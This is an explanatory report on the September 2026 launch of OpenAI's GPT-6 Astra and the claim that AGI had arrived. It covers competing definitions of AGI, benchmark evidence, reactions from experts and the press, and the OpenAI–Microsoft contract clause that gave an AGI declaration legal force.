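# The first announcement of AGI: how markets, governments, workers and the public react

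## What it means to announce AGI, and what decides how people react

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology, according to *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made it popular among computer scientists from 2001 on. AGI is now a declared goal of some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. An announcement of AGI is a public statement that such a system exists. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, came close to making one in September 2026, when he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra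 debuts*, 2026).

### Rival definitions

Nobody has settled what would count as AGI, so it is less odd than it sounds for a company to leave the question to its customers. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, since no single person outperforms other people at most paid work. It is also hard to check, because a system's economic value tends to show only once people use it, and laws or safety concerns may delay that use regardless of what the system can do.

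*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if it matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, the paper splits cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper describes its target as human-level AI, which it distinguishes from "economy-level" AI, and does not offer the score as a forecast of automation. A model could therefore score 100% and still fall well short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

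Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide AGI into levels. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. The higher levels are "Expert", "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". They rated ChatGPT as Emerging in September 2023. They think Competent is closest to what most people have meant by AGI, and they put OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at Exceptional. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from the same company, proposes comparing AI with human performance on each of ten cognitive faculties.

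Whether GPT-6 Astra looks like AGI depends heavily on the test. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out even what the goal is. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it could keep only written notes. In the first set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The same model did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. It scored 20.8%, according to the comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

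Neither number establishes whether AGI has been reached. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because its games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules. The freelance figure comes from a competitor's product page, and freelance projects are only a small part of the economy. Still, in September 2026, both someone who wanted to announce AGI and someone who wanted to deny it could cite a test.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar comparison more formally. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. He did all the scoring himself, and the individual results are now dated because they rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. His more lasting point is that whoever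 sets the working definition has the power to decide when AGI can be declared, and company valuations and regulation may depend on that date. Brockman gave no definition, and neither did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when he said the same month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes both omissions and adds that no generally accepted test exists.

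### Capability, announcement and use

The arrival of AGI involves at least three separate events: somebody builds a system with the capability, somebody announces it publicly, and large numbers of people start using it. These can happen months or years apart. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that OpenAI attributed the proposed proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. If so, that capability existed while customers had no access to it. Astra itself went to a limited set of organisations on launch day and to paying subscribers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

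Use across a whole economy takes longer still. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, but he gave one to five years for half of entry-level office jobs to disappear. He attributed the difference to lag. Widespread use can also come before the announcement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI. If they were right, their announcement came after millions of people had started using it.

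On the morning after AGI is announced, hardly any office or factory runs differently, but people's expectations have changed, and they sell shares, draft bills or drop out of a degree as a result. A false announcement can have the same effects. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about AGI attract money and political attention precisely because nobody can verify them yet. He also doubted that AGI was technically feasible. That doubt is harder to defend now, but his explanation of why the promises attract support does not depend on it.

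In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, the economist Tom Cunningham works through an extreme case of how much a believer's expectations should move. He assumes an AGI that can do every task any human can, including physical ones, and a supply of it that starts at 100 million human-equivalents and doubles every year. In a standard growth model where labour has a two-thirds share, doubling the labour force with capital unchanged multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. (The draft gives a rise of one third, which is too low.) Once capital grows too, output eventually doubles roughly every year. Slow adoption does little to prevent this fast growth. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times the starting level, and 3.5% of the gap is more than the economy's entire output at the start.

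The usual reply is that bottlenecks will hold back growth, because other work has to wait for jobs that AI cannot do. Cunningham answers that a world with such jobs does not have AGI yet. That is true under his definition, but a system could meet the well-educated-adult standard and still leave plenty of bottlenecks in place. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected only about 1.5% more GDP growth from rapid AI progress than from slow progress. Two people can therefore both believe an AGI announcement and still disagree about whether it matters much.

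### Who could make the announcement

A company is the most likely source of the announcement. It stands to gain investment, customers and recruits, and it can choose a definition that its product meets. It also risks its reputation and attracts regulators' attention. A contract with Microsoft once complicated the decision for OpenAI by giving a declaration of AGI legal force. A rival's announcement could also be awkward for OpenAI, because its charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Companies are not always keen to use the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter had. OpenAI's president made his remarks less than five months later.

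A government could announce AGI after inspecting a system that outsiders cannot see. It would gain some control over the timing and a reason to ask for new powers. But it would alert rival states and take on responsibility for whatever came next. It might also seem to be promoting the company involved.

A leaked claim of AGI carries some weight because the employee behind it risks a career or prosecution and, unlike the company, has no product to sell. But the company can deny the claim, outsiders may have nothing to check, and ministries and central banks will have had no warning.

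Outside testers have the least commercial interest in announcing AGI, and they stand to lose the most if they are wrong. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to that when Astra nearly achieved one. A *credible* announcement is one that most informed outsiders accept because they can check the evidence or trust the source. The testers' caution makes such an announcement harder to get, because the people with the strongest motive to announce AGI are the ones outsiders have most reason to discount.

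### Three questions about any reaction

How people react to news of a new technology depends on whether they believe it, how far it differs from what they expected, and whether anyone can act on it. These three questions apply to an atomic bomb or a satellite as well as to a language model, and most of what looks puzzling about public reactions comes from treating them as one.

Share prices make the difference between belief and surprise easy to see. Suppose a share is worth $150 in a world with AGI and $100 in a world without it, and investors put the odds of AGI at 60%. The share should trade near $130. An announcement that moves the odds to 70% adds $5, less than 4%. In general the change is

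(*q* − *p*) × (*V*₁ − *V*₀),

where *p* and *q* are the odds before and after the news, and *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the share's value with and without AGI. Belief is *q*. Surprise is the difference between *q* and *p*. If everybody accepts the announcement but everybody saw it coming, the price barely moves, and investors say the news was already "priced in". A claim that most people doubt can still cause a jolt if it lifts the odds from almost nothing to one in five.

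Something similar seems to hold outside markets. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, meaning that human judges could not reliably tell it from a person in conversation, the result hardly made the news because people had grown used to chatbots over the previous few years. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that people in the 1990s might have reached for their nuclear weapons if they had been shown what such systems can do.

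The ability to act on the announcement varies widely. A fund manager can sell within seconds, while a legislature needs months and has to know what the bill should say. A fifty-year-old accountant who fully believes the announcement may find nothing useful to do right away and keep going to work, which is easy to mistake for disbelief.

### One day, or a slow and disputed crossing

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser doubts that AGI will have a clear start date like those of the film machines HAL 9000, which began operating on 12 January 1992, and Skynet, which became self-aware on 29 August 1997. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties, so where to draw a sharp line is a matter of choice. Benjamin Larsen, who leads work on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, also says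 that we will not wake up one morning to find that AGI has arrived. He describes today's systems as "jagged", meaning superhuman at some things and poor at others. Morris and colleagues likewise based their levels on the idea that the path deserves more attention than any single endpoint.

Events after the Astra launch fit this picture rather well, since rival systems appeared before anyone could have settled whether Astra was the first AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 by 13 October 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% by 9 November.

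AGI could seem to arrive suddenly, partly because capabilities can jump sharply between models. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the same test, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A few months later Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. Developers also keep stronger models in house, so the public can encounter several advances at once. A sudden realisation also depends more on people than on machines. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2024 and tries one again two years later sees all that progress in one afternoon. If a headline or a round of layoffs led many such people to do this in the same week, AGI would seem to have arrived almost overnight, even if progress had been smooth. The gradual view is probably right that no experiment will fix a date for AGI, but it is much less useful for predicting when the public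 will notice.

AI developers have discussed the aftermath themselves, including at a Davos session in January 2026 called "The Day After AGI" with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, opened by admitting that the title was perhaps premature, and much of the hour went to timelines, jobs and chip sales to China. Amodei roughly stood by his forecast of Nobel-level AI across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and Hassabis kept to even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. When Minton Beddoes suggested that Amodei could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Hassabis thought a popular backlash was a real risk, called the time after AGI "uncharted territory", and said he was constantly surprised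 by how few professional economists were working on it.

Six months earlier, the computer scientist David Duvenaud had helped convene a workshop on life after AGI. Afterwards he said there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. But he came away convinced that historical parallels were useful because they made abstract talk about AGI more concrete.

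## The GPT-6 Astra launch of September 2026: what was claimed and who accepted it

OpenAI talked about GPT-6 Astra for almost a month before releasing it. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training, and on 1 September it made the Critical rating official. *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* (2026), an article on the large Chinese news portal 凤凰网, recounts this build-up and says some of it may have been marketing.

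### From Altman's podcast to Huang's post

Also on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was the guest on the first episode of a new podcast, as Sources' *Trailer* had advertised. He described AGI as "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). (凤凰网 reported that he stopped just short of the second phrase.)

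Altman had gone back and forth on AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build it, but by that August he said the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). In July 2026 he said that AGI was very close and that the company's GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙).

At a closed briefing for reporters on 3 September, Brockman hedged nearly everything he said about AGI. He called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He told reporters they could reasonably call Astra the first AGI if they wanted to. But he added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment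 he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes this exchange from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman's plainest statement, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), was "For me personally, I do think we're there". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

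Only Brockman's personal remark amounts to a claim that AGI exists, and it is his own opinion. The slogan was deliberate, since he had already said "we're into the AGI era now" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. In that interview he was even vaguer about which model qualified, saying that the one to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

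OpenAI's launch page called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" but did not claim it was AGI, which left reporters to decide whether the company had announced AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. A few hours later, Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI.

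Hardly anyone could check the claims for themselves at first, because access was limited to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted-access programme, and paying subscribers had to wait. A spokesperson told Forlini that the slow start would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". The next day, the blogger Reece (2026) called the announcement "a bit anticlimactic" because most people did not have access yet.

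Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra, and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2026), he deleted a post saying that OpenAI had trained the model on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then gave the number as 100,000. Hunter Horsley, who runs a crypto company, called Huang the "most credible referee". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

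### Why "first" is disputed

Huang had already announced AGI once that year. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "We've achieved AGI", and Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) noted that no one could agree on what that meant. Huang set a low standard, which an AI agent could meet by creating an app that briefly went viral and was worth a billion dollars before dying away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World. He pointed to the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw in March and to Astra in September, and TechSpot thought that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

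Others had already claimed AGI, or come close to it. In 2023, Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. Marcus replied in *The Sparks of AGI?* that a calculator might qualify by such a loose standard. In January 2025, a headline reported that an OpenAI model had passed an "AGI threshold", but in the interview behind it Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" (both in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). Before the Astra launch, Altman also suggested on another podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", Windows Central reported.

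The novelist Robin Sloan made the most thoughtful of these earlier claims in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan argued that the important word in AGI is "general". Developers built earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold for one purpose each, whereas language models turned out to handle almost anything. On this view, generality had already arrived, and nobody would ever know exactly when. This is a reasonable reading of the word, but it leaves out how well a system does the work, which is what most people who worry about AGI are worried about.

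OpenAI's launch results weaken the claim that Astra was the first AGI. They show Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same week, scoring higher than Astra on a widely used composite of AI tests. Anyone who considers Astra AGI because of its overall ability would find it hard to deny that Fable 5.1 is AGI too.

### The evidence

The strongest result was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. In the spring, no leading model had reached 1%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. ARC Prize wrote "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt" in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, its April study of 458 human players.

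The same model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only its notes. The higher score came with an adapter that uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning as well, and condenses long sessions to keep earlier work available.

OpenAI's Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% without the adapter, depending on how much it reasoned before each move. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off. This suggests that Astra could work out the rules of the games well enough and mainly had trouble retaining what it had learned. In games it solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) with it.

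Which number is fairer depends on the comparison. A person playing these games remembers their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter seems closer to human conditions. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which is also the only way to compare rival companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI says its changes to the settings do not specifically target the test. 凤凰网 explained the changes in some detail and concluded that they were somewhat like playing with a cheat program.

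Memory and tools had raised another model's score just before the launch. In August, Nvidia reported 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a system built around Claude Opus 5, which scores only about 30% by itself. Astra's result is more impressive because ARC Prize tested it on games that had been held back, whereas developers can study the public games in advance. Even so, a high score depends partly on the software around the model.

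The results on computer use and professional work were good but much less dramatic. The table gives scores from OpenAI's launch page, alongside those of the best rival listed there.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (predecessor) | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline part) | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
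| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Composite of many tests | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Brockman tied the "AGI era" to computer use. He argued that an AI that can work a screen, keyboard and mouse can use any software that people can, without programmers building a special connection for each application. Astra was also faster than its predecessor, taking about 40 minutes per OSWorld task instead of 75. But its accuracy was only 2.4 points higher than that of a competitor that nobody was calling the start of a new era, and its score on office automation was still below half.

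TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left out results from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. The company's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so this was the most relevant result it could have published. OpenAI may have omitted it because the model scored poorly, but there are other possible explanations, such as the test having become too easy to separate new models from old ones.

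The evidence also included new mathematics. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, down from the previous best bound of 240. Unlike a benchmark score, a theorem that nobody had proved before can hardly reflect practice on similar questions, but it is evidence about only one kind of work.

### What the experts made of it

ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading systems can do but declined to call it AGI. Its staff were surprised that Astra needed about half as many moves per level as a person, because they had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more. ARC Prize now wants tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself.

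In a report dated 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to a test of whether a machine could hold ordinary jobs. Nobody had run many of these tests on Astra, so much of the comparison was impossible. For the imitation game, the society had results only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one model with everything a company's systems can do together. That applies to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came from an internal model stronger than Astra.

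In his first reaction, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus treated Astra as a genuine advance but complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access. He wrote that initial enthusiasm had often faded in the past. He was harsher about Huang, who in his view had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

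Marcus prefers a test he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, for a bet they made at the end of 2024 about what AI could do by the end of 2027. It has ten tasks, and they agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Some tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or picking up an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others are to write books of Pulitzer Prize quality and to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. That assessment may have been too strict even then, because one task is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI had used Astra to do this for its Navier–Stokes proof.

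The great merit of the ten tasks is that Marcus and Brundage wrote them down long before Astra existed. But very few humans could pass them, and an adult who has never written a prize-winning book or made a Nobel-level discovery is still generally intelligent. Marcus also helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, which sets a much lower bar, and he did not use it against Huang.

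The consultancy Forrester made the fullest case for accepting the claim that Astra was AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts accused independent critics of moving the goalposts from AGI to superintelligence. The analysts had defined AGI in August 2025, before the launch, as software that pursues goals across different domains by teaching itself, collaborating and building its own tools. Astra wrote software libraries in the middle of a game without being told to, which they counted as tool-building. It also corrected itself as it played, but lost what it had learned when the session ended. They considered collaboration its weakest area because it cannot adapt to a colleague over months.

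Forrester usefully explains its reasoning, but the first of its four stages of AGI requires only that a system act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That falls well short of what most people mean by AGI, and the analysts seem partly aware of this, since they describe Astra as barely competent. They also put "Astra, or Claude Fable" in the same category, so their verdict doesn't support the idea that Astra was first.

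Two Australian researchers rejected the claim for different reasons when Information Age asked them. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, treated it as a factual claim that was probably false. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", for instance, doesn't specify which humans or at what tasks. Her objection is hard to answer, but it also applies to confident claims that Astra was not AGI.

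### The first 48 hours in the press

Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, predicted on launch day that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era". VentureBeat and Axios used the phrase in their headlines, in quotation marks, but *Fortune* led with Astra's ability to use a computer and did not mention AGI until about halfway down. Android Authority attributed the belief that the AGI era had begun to one founder. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, led with the lower score, as few other writers did.

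Even reporters who used the slogan quickly moved on from it. Franzen called it "unusually consequential framing" but told his business readers that Astra's skill with software might matter more to them. By 4 September, The Next Web (2026) had complained that talk of AGI overshadowed the more concrete evidence in the benchmarks. Siegler thought treating the term flippantly would feed a growing backlash against AI, since people would hear that the world had changed overnight and then find that it had not.

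In China, 凤凰网 published a long article shortly before noon Beijing time on 4 September, within hours of the launch. Its headline translates as "GPT-6 Astra goes live: has the AGI era really arrived?", and the text below it said that ordinary users would have to wait longer for access. The article explained the 62.7% and 99.9% figures and reported Brockman's slogan together with his own hedges and Altman's remark about marketing. It also reported that OpenAI had helped to fund a mathematics benchmark on which Astra scored 97.6%, and had exclusive access to some of its problems. One article can't represent the whole Chinese press, but this one was at least as sceptical as the American coverage. It focused mainly on practical matters, such as a price two and a half times that of the previous model and OpenAI's growing say over who may use which abilities.

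### Whether the claim was credible

Most informed outsiders who gave a view in the first week did not accept that Astra was AGI, so the claim was not a credible announcement. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) aptly described it as a historical claim, meaning that Brockman was suggesting how people would one day see this period and had not measured anything against a standard. Nobody can confirm or refute such a claim in the week it is made.

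OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave outsiders another reason for doubt. Brockman may well have been sincere, but his hedges are weak evidence either way, because even a company bent on impressing investors would have reason to use them. A flat declaration is easier to disprove, and investors who feel misled by one may sue. An executive's personal opinion about a "fuzzy" term carries much less risk and gets most of the same headlines.

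Pachocki's warnings are better evidence that people inside OpenAI took Astra seriously. He told reporters that the company would hold off on further scaling if it lost too much of its ability to monitor its models, and such a promise doesn't help sell shares. The evidence is imperfect, though, because warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it.

The improvement was much easier to believe than the claim of AGI. ARC Prize had measured the jump independently, and even Marcus accepted that there had been progress. The score also surprised people. Forrester's analysts wrote that their first stage of AGI had come a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible, although they had forecast that it would arrive between 2026 and 2030. The word "AGI" was much less surprising after Huang's declaration in March and Altman's comments in July.

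People could do little about the announcement at first. Most could not try the model on 3 September, and when companies got access, Astra stayed off until an administrator enabled it. They could still plan ahead, and Forrester told its clients to ask what they would do differently if a more independent AGI appeared the following year. Bauschard considered Astra only "proto-AGI", but he argued that schools should start changing anyway, because a system can undermine the assumptions behind schooling long before everyone agrees on what to call it.

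## The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that gave an AGI declaration legal force

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract in April 2026. The newsletter Tech Trenches quoted Brockman as saying at the Astra briefing that, as a result, there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Until the rewrite, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, had tied billions of dollars to the arrival of AGI. In the six months before the rewrite, they had also included a procedure for checking whether AGI had arrived.

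### What Microsoft agreed to in 2019

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. OpenAI later said on its website that the board of its controlling nonprofit would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI, as CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* reported. Microsoft could therefore sell only what OpenAI built before AGI. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

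The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The 36-page document uses the definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, changed from plural to singular, as quoted in TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Including that definition in a contract meant that a court might one day have to interpret it.

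Reports differ on why Microsoft accepted the clause, though they may describe different executives. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing the company's ability to train models with Google's, according to emails in court files that GeekWire examined.

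The concession became more expensive for Microsoft as OpenAI succeeded. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, and a memo to its board that January projected a $92 billion return, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

### A definition in dollars

The 2023 agreement reportedly contained a more concrete test. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

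The profit test makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, because an unremarkable but very popular product could pass it and a system that made great discoveries and gave them away would fail. It works better as a contract term, since investors would not lose the technology until it could pay them what OpenAI had promised. But it was hard to check because it depended on the *ability* to generate the profits, so the companies could have ended up in court over a profit forecast.

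Futurism describes the profit test differently. In its account, OpenAI could invoke the clause by declaring either AGI or "sufficient AGI", and the profit test applied only to the second. This fits better with OpenAI's public statements that its board would decide, which would have been rather misleading if only profits counted.

### Why a threat to declare AGI was useful

Under the original clause, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration because it could have withheld its best new models from Microsoft and kept more of the income from them. Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. This would have been a weak case under the 2019 definition because programming is only one occupation. Even so, Microsoft would have faced a long lawsuit with its access to new models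 in doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a legal dispute almost inevitable.

OpenAI also had good reasons to hold back. It depended on Microsoft for computing, and in 2025 it needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. A large investment led by Japan's SoftBank depended on completing that change by the end of the year. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its share of the invested capital gave it an effective veto, according to GeekWire. Each company could therefore seriously harm the other, and they had come to use the question of whether AGI existed as leverage in a dispute about ownership and cloud computing.

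The Decoder pointed out that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, both played down the term AGI while their companies' deal depended on it, so neither was a disinterested judge of it. Nadella may have been right to play it down, but Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI.

### The expert panel

The companies settled on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, any declaration of AGI would still come from OpenAI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. The table compares the three sets of terms.

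| | 2019 to October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, panel verifies | Published terms require no decision |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Nothing once OpenAI reaches AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | AGI excluded from commercial terms | Arrangement ends when panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

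Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last only until AGI, and so would the rule that developers had to access OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare early. It paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source quoted in Quartz (2026). At its 2025 revenue of roughly $20 billion, that comes to about $4 billion a year, and the amount would grow with sales.

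Microsoft now had much less reason to resist a declaration. It could keep using new models whatever the panel decided, and it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. If verification had raised OpenAI's value by 3%, the gain on that stake would have roughly offset the loss of a year's payments. The new terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, limits on computing power would apply only until somebody declared AGI. The longer licence probably did more than the panel to make a declaration acceptable to Microsoft.

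The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too soon, but the published terms gave it no power to start an inquiry if OpenAI declared too late or not at all. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept it for internal use, the panel would have had no declaration to verify.

### What the panel would have had to decide

The companies did not name the panel's members in their announcement or explain who would choose them and by what criteria. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, both companies said in the same published statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026), but they did not publish the definition.

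If the 2019 wording still applied, the panel would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. It could count occupations, hours or wages, and the answers might differ. It would also have had to decide whether physical work counted. Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", which would exclude physical work. That could decide the outcome, since a language model without a body cannot lay bricks or lift a patient. Finally, the panel would have had to decide which humans the system had to outperform, because beating the average lawyer is much easier than beating a good one.

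Finding good evidence that a system was AGI would have been just as difficult. OpenAI's GDPval test has tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches notes that these are single tasks, not whole jobs that people hold for months. A better test would have the system work in real companies for long periods, but OpenAI would probably have released another model before the results came in.

Astra would probably have failed under the 2019 wording. Its published scores on freelance projects and office automation were far too low for a system that outperforms people at most paid work. A panel with access to OpenAI's internal models might have seen stronger evidence, but Brockman was not describing those models.

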